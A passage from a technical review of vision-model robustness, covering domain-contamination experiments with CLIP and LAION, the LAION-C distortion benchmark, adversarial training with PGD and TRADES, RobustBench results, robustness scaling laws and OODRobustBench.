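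A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8 percent on the sketches, down from 50.2 percent. A model on the ImageNet line with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14 percent. The deleted images therefore accounted for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. On artistic renditions, the corresponding deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

This rules out the simplest form of the coverage view, in which CLIP succeeds because it has seen near-copies of the test images, but not the broader form. The procedure deleted a sketch of a tortoise if it closely resembled a test sketch, but left sketches of other animals, and even of tortoises drawn differently enough, so the network could still learn what sketches look like in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had no way to define the exact boundary of a whole domain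 such as sketches, though several of them found one a year later.

### Removing a whole domain

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) addresses domain contamination directly. The team set out to train CLIP only on photographs and test it on renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

They began by labeling 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, even if it was grainy or had a watermark, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Tattoos on a visible arm, for example, were labeled ambiguous. One person labeled all the images, and two others relabeled 3,000 of them. The majority vote agreed with the original label 93 percent of the time.

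The researchers then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labeled images, and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98 percent of the images it accepted from a separate validation set were correct. At that threshold, the classifier for natural images recognized only 41 percent of the natural images in the validation set. From 200 million images, it kept 57 million, which the researchers named LAION-Natural. The other classifier produced a set of 16 million renditions, and the researchers did not use the rest.

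The same classifiers showed that the earlier deletion had left more than 11 million clear renditions in its most heavily pruned dataset, at least 6.4 percent of the images. They also found photographs in the rendition tests, so the researchers removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets too.

They trained the same CLIP design from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each: LAION-Natural, a random sample of LAION, and two versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for three of the four resulting models.

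| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION sample | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell to 0.45 of the random sample's score, while accuracy on natural images rose by almost 3 points, so the network had not become worse in general. The filter had also removed tens of millions of ambiguous images, whose absence might have caused the fall, but adding clear renditions alone was enough to restore the lost accuracy (third row).

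The effective robustness figures show the same split. On shifts between kinds of photograph, such as household objects in unusual poses, the model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as the other LAION models. On renditions, its effective robustness fell close to that of ImageNet-trained networks.

To check whether 57 million photographs were too few, as a supporter of the scale view might argue, Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the model trained on photographs scored about 0.4 times as high on most rendition tests as the model trained on an equal-sized random sample. Training on fourteen times as many images improved both models but did not close the gap.

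The networks did learn something about renditions from photographs. Those trained on a larger fixed set of photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding many more photographs.

The experiment used the same fairly small vision transformer design throughout, so it varied the amount of data but not the size of the network. The results therefore don't show whether a larger network would carry more over from photographs to drawings. Size could matter, since robustness to masks rose steeply with network size among the DINOv2 models in the previous section, which were trained on the same data. The filter may also have changed which objects appear in the data, because the researchers did not balance the categories. But this probably doesn't explain most of the fall, since the results on natural images improved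 slightly.

### Why CLIP's advantage disappears with a second reference test

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without deleting anything, by using the plane described in the first section in place of the usual line. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test drawn from LAION, the predicted accuracy under a shift is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

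LAION has captions but no category labels, so Shi and colleagues made the second test by searching the captions for ImageNet category names and holding out a balanced sample of the matching images. They fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two.

Ordinary accuracy accounted for 28 percent of the variance in accuracy on sketches when ImageNet was the only reference, and 94 percent with both references. Adding the second reference also brought the effective robustness of the LAION models, averaged over four shifts, down from +5.96 points to zero, and that of the ImageNet models up from −5.05 points to almost zero. The plane fitted with both references worked fairly well for larger CLIP models left out of the fit. Two public models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with one reference and 1.3 with two, although 7.5 points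 remained on artistic renditions.

The advantage disappears because ImageNet accuracy alone understates what a LAION model has learned, the mismatch described in the first section. CLIP still recognizes many more sketches than an ImageNet classifier does. The zero means that its accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on the two reference tests. But one of those tests, the LAION test, probably contains sketches. Shi and colleagues assume that images from ImageNet and LAION are close to each other compared with a set of only sketches, but by the later count of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, at least 7.9 percent of LAION images are renditions. A model that learned to read drawings from LAION would also score higher on the LAION test, and on the plane this skill would count as ordinary accuracy. The result fits the coverage view well, but it can't show how well a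 network would recognize sketches if it had not trained on drawings.

The method also requires evaluators to know what each model learned from, which excludes models with private training data. That includes OpenAI's original CLIP.

### Distortions that the web probably lacks

An evaluator can invent unfamiliar images for the test instead of removing familiar ones from the training data. LAION-C, the set of bizarre distortions mentioned in the first section, was designed to do this. Li and colleagues applied six distortions, each at five levels of intensity, to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could do it too. The full set has about 131,000 images.

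The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Nobody saw more than two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each one.

They also took one large vision transformer, trained on 2 billion LAION images, and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. They did this to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, but the experiment also measures how much direct exposure improves accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. For each distortion, the "best model" column gives the highest score among the 18 models with published results, excluding the fine-tuned one.

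| Distortion | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Best model (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of matching color replace the tiles of the image | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines: short colored strokes redraw the image | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitch: blocks and color channels slide sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard: brightness jumps between squares | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 |
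| Geometric shapes: hundreds of figures cover the image | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the image | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on vertical lines by 42 points, and accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points, to 99.2 percent. Even a model trained on billions of web images thus had a great deal left to learn from direct exposure. (The paper's breakdown by intensity implies different scores for geometric shapes and stickers, especially before fine-tuning, so the figures in those two rows are less certain.)

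The comparison with people is the strongest evidence against the coverage view. The best models roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 20 percent over all six, while the best model averaged 67.5 percent. If none of these models were trained on the distortions, coverage cannot explain a gap of almost 50 points.

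It is hard to establish whether the models' training data included these distortions. Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that the distortions are rare in web data. One is the distance in feature space reported in the first section, which is an average over whole datasets and could be large even if LAION contained many thousands of similar pictures. The other is that models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, so LAION-C's images are probably less familiar. But this second argument weakens the reply it is meant to support. If low scores are evidence that a distortion is unfamiliar, then the 98.6 percent on the luminance checkerboard is evidence that uneven lighting is familiar. The vertical lines, where the best model scored 58 percent, are a better test of generalization, and the models beat people only narrowly on them.

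Some models may also have been exposed to part of the difficulty through their training method rather than their training images. EVA, the model with the best overall score, was trained by masked image modeling, in which a network reconstructs the hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with stickers and geometric shapes, which also hide parts of the image. EVA's robustness to them would still be incidental, because its developers were not trying to make it robust to stickers, but the challenge would not be entirely new to the model.

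The models also may not be recognizing the object. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92 percent of it, and the researchers suspect that models then rely on the visible background. Models and people tended to fail on different images, too. A model that beats people on this test can find usable cues in a damaged picture, but those cues might not help if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

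### How much robustness remains without coverage

For renditions, the answer depends on the measure. The network trained only on photographs kept 45 percent of the accuracy of its counterpart trained on a random sample. Chance is below 1 percent with this many categories, so this is real generalization. But the network's effective robustness on renditions fell nearly to the level of ImageNet classifiers, so the remaining accuracy mostly reflects the ability of any good photograph classifier to recognize some drawings. CLIP's advantage over such classifiers came largely from having seen drawings.

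LAION-C suggests a larger share. On the four distortions with consistent figures, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 55 to 90 percent of its accuracy afterward. The lower end, for mosaics and vertical lines, is probably closer to the true share, because those distortions are harder and the training data is less likely to have included anything like them. Guessing among 16 categories also adds about 6 percentage points to any score.

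These two experiments suggest that a network keeps about half its accuracy under a shift when its training data contains no examples of that shift. The estimate is rough because it comes from one small network and one large one, tested only on images, and it covers only shifts that were not chosen to defeat the network. It still counts against the strong forms of both views. A network that had learned only what its data covered would have scored near chance, and one whose skill made it robust to any style would not have lost more than half its accuracy on drawings.

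### Newer models

Repeating the deletion experiment on a current commercial model would require its training data and the means to retrain it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train 28 small CLIP models, and a frontier model would need far more. The newest general-purpose models in the LAION-C study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. GPT-4o averaged 54 percent and Gemini 50 percent, close to the best human scores but below those of the best specialized vision models. Their developers have not published the training data, so it is unclear whether these scores reflect what the data covered or the models' ability to generalize beyond it.

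Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, so more recent work has looked for substitutes. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) define an unfamiliar example as one whose meaning a model has probably learned only weakly, such as an object at the edge of a scene that captions rarely mention, or a common object in an abnormal form. To find such examples, they used contrastive models similar to CLIP to score how well each object's name matched the image, kept the objects with unusually poor matches, and had people check the results. The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. All ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these examples than on ordinary ones, even though the objects belonged to common categories.

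This suggests that broad training data does not prepare models equally well for everything it contains. A category can appear millions of times while some of its forms and settings remain rare. But the selection of examples makes the result hard to interpret. An object that several models match poorly with its name may be small, blurred or half hidden, and difficult for any model however often it appeared in training. Lin and colleagues report very little overlap in meaning between their examples and the training data of open models, which supports their reading. However, they did not remove anything from a model's training data, so the benchmark can show where newer models are weak, but not how much their strength elsewhere depends on having seen similar images.

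## The view that robustness has to be trained

A network can keep about half its accuracy under a shift it has never encountered, but its accuracy usually falls close to zero when someone chooses the shift to defeat it. People who hold that robustness has to be trained cite this difference. They argue that ordinary training never searches for a network's worst failures and so can't remove them, and that a larger network or dataset doesn't change this.

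### Why ordinary training misses the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average error small:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer to image x is when the correct label is y, and E is the average over the training data. An altered image affects this average only if something like it occurs in the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, ways to move every value up or down by exactly 8 steps. If one in a trillion of these fools the network, training on random noise will almost never include one. But there are still about 10⁹¹³ that do, and an attacker can use the network's gradients to find one.

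In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger networks resist adversarial attacks better. They attacked three DINOv2 networks, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on an image retrieval task in which the network must rank photographs of the same Oxford landmark first. They measured performance by mean average precision, where a perfect ranking scores 100 percent. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3/255. Without an attack, the networks scored 84.5, 88.2 and 88.9 percent. Under three attacks, none scored above 1.6 percent.

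Zimmerli and colleagues found that size helped much more against masks in this same family. The two results are compatible because nobody had chosen the masks by studying the network. A fourteenfold increase in size made the networks much more robust to a fixed obstacle, but barely more robust to a search for their weaknesses.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was that confident. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs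 of one class varied in 10 to 20, depending on the measure. CLIP's samples also varied in most of the available dimensions, more than 135,000 of 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful one.

A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

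Each sample began as fresh noise, so part of the measured spread probably comes from the starting points. But reaching a confident "cat" from almost any starting point would be enough for an attacker. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, although even the most robust networks had dimensions far from that of real photographs.

### Adversarial training, step by step

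Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep even that loss small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used common settings for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the procedure for each batch of images is as follows.

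1. Add a random change of at most 8 to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change to a value now exceeds 8, cut it back to 8. This is the projection.
5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then attack the next batch using the new weights.

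Suppose three original pixel values are 120, 64 and 200, the changes so far are +7, −3 and +1, and the gradients are +0.03, −0.0001 and −0.2. Moving each value by 2 gives changes of +9, −5 and −1, and the projection cuts the first to +8. The attacked values are then 128, 59 and 199. The second value moved as far as the third in this step, although its gradient is 2,000 times smaller, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign here. The limit applies to each value separately, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

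Changing the weights in step 6 also changes which attack is worst, so it isn't obvious that the step works. The 2017 paper justifies it with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. PGD finds only an approximately worst image, so the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee progress, but the loss under attack fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

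Many developers now use a variant called TRADES, which trains on the original image x and its attacked version x′ together:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The second term measures how much the network's answers to the two images differ. A larger β puts more weight on consistent answers and less on correct answers to unaltered images.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses only the network's outputs. Croce and colleagues explain that each attack runs only on the images the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All come from RobustBench except the last, which comes from *Vision Transformers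 Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose model is not on the leaderboard.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, the 2017 method | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
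| Bartoldson and colleagues, first on the leaderboard | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The second entry adds an operation to the same network. This entry scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack but 73.10 percent under an attack adapted to it, so the added operation probably made the network harder to attack by standard means rather than more robust.

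The ten highest entries on the leaderboard are all adversarially trained networks or additions to them, which strongly supports the view. But the leaderboard's rules contribute to this result. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimization problem for each input, because such defenses often just make attacks harder to compute.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, the top RobustBench model reaches about 43 percent. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 60 percent on ImageNet, but with a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

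### The costs in accuracy, data and compute

Papers on adversarial training rarely report how accurate the same network would have been without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. At the usual ℓ∞ limits, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points.

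The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5 percent accuracy. It is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary WideResNet in the table, but it is a larger network and was trained on hundreds of millions of additional images.

When a network is adversarially trained on a small dataset, its robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, a problem that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls robust overfitting. Developers therefore generate additional training images with diffusion models. Wu and colleagues' network reached 57 percent robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 74 percent when nine in ten training images were synthetic.

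The attack steps also take time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. *Generalist++* (2025) used only three steps in its ImageNet experiments to save compute.

### How far more compute can take it

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying network size, loss, number of attack steps and use of synthetic images. They took the best result at each level of compute C and fitted a power law:

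robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 · C^0.01

Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which raises 60 percent to 61.4. Going from 60 to 70 percent would take about five million times the compute. The exponent is rounded to one digit, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 30,000 to many trillions, which is discouraging even at the low end. When the researchers followed an existing recipe for a model with a published robust accuracy of 63.6 percent, their copy reached only 59.9.

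The next year, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7 percent, partly by using far more synthetic data, 300 million images compared with 1 million. Their scaling law includes the data:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Even with perfect synthetic images, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the compute used for the paper's best model. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, but scale alone would be a practical solution only if the estimate were too high by many orders of magnitude.

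The predicted ceiling may come from the test rather than the networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer fit its original label. In some of these, the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. An error on an invalid image isn't a failure of robustness, and excluding these images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent. The study was small and its participants weren't independent, but it suggests that the leaderboard somewhat understates progress.

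More recent results also show slow gains. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, roughly tripling the size of a vision transformer raised robust accuracy from 71.3 to 72.2 percent, while training the smaller network three times as long instead raised it to 72.5. The 75 percent in the table came from the larger network with five times as much training. Size helps when a network is trained against attacks, but it made almost no difference for the undefended DINOv2 networks.

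### Can a filter replace the training?

Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 to test a defense that needs no training. The defense rounds each color channel to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels (a printing technique called dithering) and then blurs the image. With three levels and blur, the smallest network kept 79.6 percent classification accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0.4 percent without the defense. When the attacker took the dithering into account, accuracy fell only to 77.3 percent.

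If these figures hold up, robustness to attack does not always have to be trained. But the adaptive attack, as described, simulates the dithering and not the blur, and an attacker could easily compute gradients through a blur. Rounding also makes gradients uninformative, which is why Croce and colleagues exclude such defenses from their ranking. Similar defenses have often failed against attacks designed for them.

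### Training on chosen corruptions

A developer who isn't worried about attackers can use a milder method: choose a set of corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and apply one at random to each training image. The objective is then

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(c(x)), y) ], with c drawn at random from the chosen set

Training on corrupted images is ordinary training on a wider range of images. The corruption doesn't depend on the weights, so training needs no inner search and little extra computation. It can work very well, as it did when Zimmerli and colleagues trained a small network on masked images.

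The random draw replaces the maximum with an average, and the two can differ greatly. A network that fails on one noise pattern in a million is 99.9999 percent accurate on random noise, but its robust accuracy is zero if an attacker can find a failing pattern for every image. Training on more random noise won't reliably fix this, because the harmful patterns rarely appear in it.

Both methods require the developer to decide in advance which changes to prepare for. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calls training on a chosen set of perturbations inherently limited because a deployed model may encounter others.

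### Are invisible attacks realistic?

A common objection is that real attackers don't behave as the standard test assumes. In the test, attackers have the network's weights but can't change any pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or draw on it, and has no reason to keep the change invisible. If the objection is right, a decade of research on this kind of attack has mattered mainly to other researchers.

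The best reply is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a network's robust accuracy can't be higher under the wider threat model than under the narrow one. If it is zero for imperceptible changes, it is zero under any threat model that includes them. Croce and colleagues therefore call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. Small changes are also convenient to study because the correct answer usually stays clear. Salvatore and colleagues make a broader version of this argument, treating adversarial examples as a warm-up for aligning AI systems with human intentions, which also requires good behavior over a space of inputs too large to check.

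It is also more plausible than it used to be that an attacker has the weights, because many products now use the same few public vision networks unchanged. Belousov and colleagues crafted images to attack only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. They did not use its language model or the questions, but PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions still fell from 77 to 33 percent. An attacker could download the encoder and prepare such an image without access to the product that uses it.

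The objection is much stronger where nobody has a reason to attack. A camera that sorts fruit will encounter dirt and poor light, but not an optimized perturbation. Adversarial training would probably lower its accuracy on clean images, and Liu and colleagues found that it also lowered accuracy under most of the natural shifts they tested. Training on photographs with dirt and poor light would take less computation and probably be more useful.

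## The view that trained robustness stays close to what was trained

On this view, deliberate training makes a network robust mainly to the changes it was trained on and similar ones. For example, a fruit-sorting camera whose network was trained on photographs with dirt and poor light will probably cope with both, but it may still fail when condensation forms on the lens. Researchers have tested this view with corruptions since 2018, and more recently with attacks on hundreds of networks.

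### From one kind of noise to another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad categories. The distortions included blur, rotation, low contrast and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

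Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise did well on all eight distortions they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the noise left out. Chance was about 6 percent, and a network trained directly on that noise scored above 70 percent.

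These networks were small by current standards and trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet. In 2018, people were more robust than standard networks to nearly all the distortions tested. The best vision models have since caught up, as Li and colleagues found with LAION-C. That progress came mostly from larger models and broader data, so it isn't evidence that training on one distortion now protects against others. The 2018 experiment is still useful because the researchers controlled which distortions each network trained on.

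### Which corruptions count as similar

The two kinds of noise look similar to people but evidently not to a network, so a person's judgment is a poor guide to how far training will carry over. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity with a network instead. In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on images made by overlaying shifted, rotated or stretched copies of a photograph. These classifiers did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, although no training image had motion blur. Overlaid shifted copies of a photograph look much like a blurred photograph.

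To measure the resemblance, they took a classifier trained without special distortions and recorded its last hidden layer, φ(x), for each image x. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it causes in these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ]

The distance from a training scheme to a test corruption is then

distance = min over sampled training transformations a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

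where the average runs over random versions c of the corruption. The minimum means that one close example is enough to make the distance small. Mintun and colleagues chose it after training a network on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. A developer can therefore include many kinds of change without having to make each one common.

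They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies widely between photographs.

If a training method succeeds because of similarity, its advantage should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. They adjusted the severity so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The last column of the table divides each method's reduction in error on the new corruptions by its reduction on ImageNet-C.

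| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Share of the gain that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (distorted network features and mixed transformations) | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |
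| AugMix (mixed simple transformations) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of transformations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half. Patch Gaussian, which trains on a single kind of noise, transferred worst, as the view predicts. AutoAugment's error rose least between the two tests, by 0.7 points, partly because it had improved by only 3 points on ImageNet-C.

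These shares depend heavily on which corruptions the test includes. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost the same error as ordinary training, about 57 percent, and AugMix would have had 54.3 percent. One of those two is a noise that resembles impulse noise, but the distance measure placed it far away, and Mintun and colleagues suspect the measure failed there.

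They also tested five networks whose robustness didn't come mainly from such training methods. One, which had learned from a very large collection of loosely labeled web images, had an error of 38.1 percent on ImageNet-C and 39.2 percent on the new corruptions. Three of the other four did better on the new set, and one did about equally well on both. This is some of the most direct evidence that incidental robustness to corruptions generalizes further than trained robustness. But it comes from only five networks, and nobody removed images with similar corruptions from the web collection.

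### Attacks and images outside the training conditions

Adversarial training raises the questions of whether a network can withstand the attack it trained against when the images are unfamiliar, and whether it can withstand other attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues investigated both in *OODRobustBench* (2023), whose final version (2024) covers 706 networks and about 60,700 evaluations. All but 15 of the networks had trained against attacks with an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit.

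The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, in which the researchers apply the familiar attack to unfamiliar images. Fifteen are the standard corruptions, and eight are natural shifts, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also has six threat shifts, in which they apply an unfamiliar attack to ordinary images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, two of the six attacks still have a norm limit. One is an ℓ∞ attack with a larger limit, 12/255, and the other is an ℓ2 attack. Of the remaining four, one warps the image slightly, one changes its colors, and two search for changes that are small according to a perceptual distance.

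The table gives results for five CIFAR-10 networks. The dataset-shift column averages the natural shifts and the corruptions with equal weight.

| Network or training method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Familiar attack (%) | Dataset shift (%) | Unfamiliar attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large WideResNet with images from a diffusion model | 93.2 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive smoothing, which combines two networks | 95.2 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
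| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| A fast form of adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The network in the first row was the most robust to the familiar attack. Its robust accuracy fell from 70.7 to 44.4 percent on shifted images, and to 35.8 percent under the unfamiliar attacks. Part of the drop on shifted images occurred because the network labeled fewer of them correctly even before any attack, 76 percent instead of 93.2. The attack success rate excludes this effect. It was about 24 percent for the familiar attack on ordinary images, 42 percent for the familiar attack on shifted images, and 62 percent for the unfamiliar attacks on ordinary images.

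The 44 percent robust accuracy on shifted images is still substantial transfer. A comparable network without adversarial training has zero robust accuracy under the standard attack, so a defense that worked only under its training conditions would score far below 44 percent on shifted images.

Some of the remaining loss may not be a failure to generalize. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 32 points on low-contrast images and 30 in fog, compared with 18 for dataset shifts overall. Lower contrast shrinks the differences between an object and its background, but the attacker can still change each pixel by 8 steps, so the same attack is stronger relative to those differences. Even a network trained on low-contrast images would probably lose some robustness.

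### What a slope below 1 means

Li, Wang and colleagues fitted lines that predict a network's robustness under a shift from its robustness to the familiar attack. Among CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ training, a network that is 10 points more robust than another to the familiar attack is on average about 6.4 points more robust to that attack on naturally shifted images and 7.9 points more robust to it on corrupted images. It is on average about 3.7 points more robust to attacks without a norm limit (warps, color changes and perceptual attacks).

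The published results imply approximately the following overall lines, where R is robust accuracy under the familiar attack, in percent:

robust accuracy under dataset shift ≈ 0.71 · R − 5.2

average robust accuracy under unfamiliar attacks ≈ 0.47 · R + 4.8

Because both slopes are below 1, the gap in robustness between familiar and unfamiliar conditions widens as networks improve. The most robust network in the table loses about 30 points on average across the two kinds of shift, while the least robust loses 18. Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. But both networks keep about the same proportion of their robustness, slightly less than 60 percent.

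Setting R to 100 gives ceilings of about 66 percent under dataset shift and 52 percent under unfamiliar attacks. A network with perfect robustness to the familiar attack would still fail on roughly half the images when the attack changed. On ImageNet the ceilings are 43 and 52 percent. These figures come from extending the lines far beyond any existing network. With R at about 90 percent, the limit Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for CIFAR-10, the lines give 59 and 47 percent.

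The fit is also much better for some attacks than for others. In the first version of the paper, robustness to the familiar ℓ∞ attack accounted for 98 percent of the variance in robustness to the larger ℓ∞ attack, but only 10 percent for warps and 2 percent for one of the perceptual attacks. A developer can therefore predict how a network will handle a larger version of the same attack, but not how it will handle a different kind of attack.

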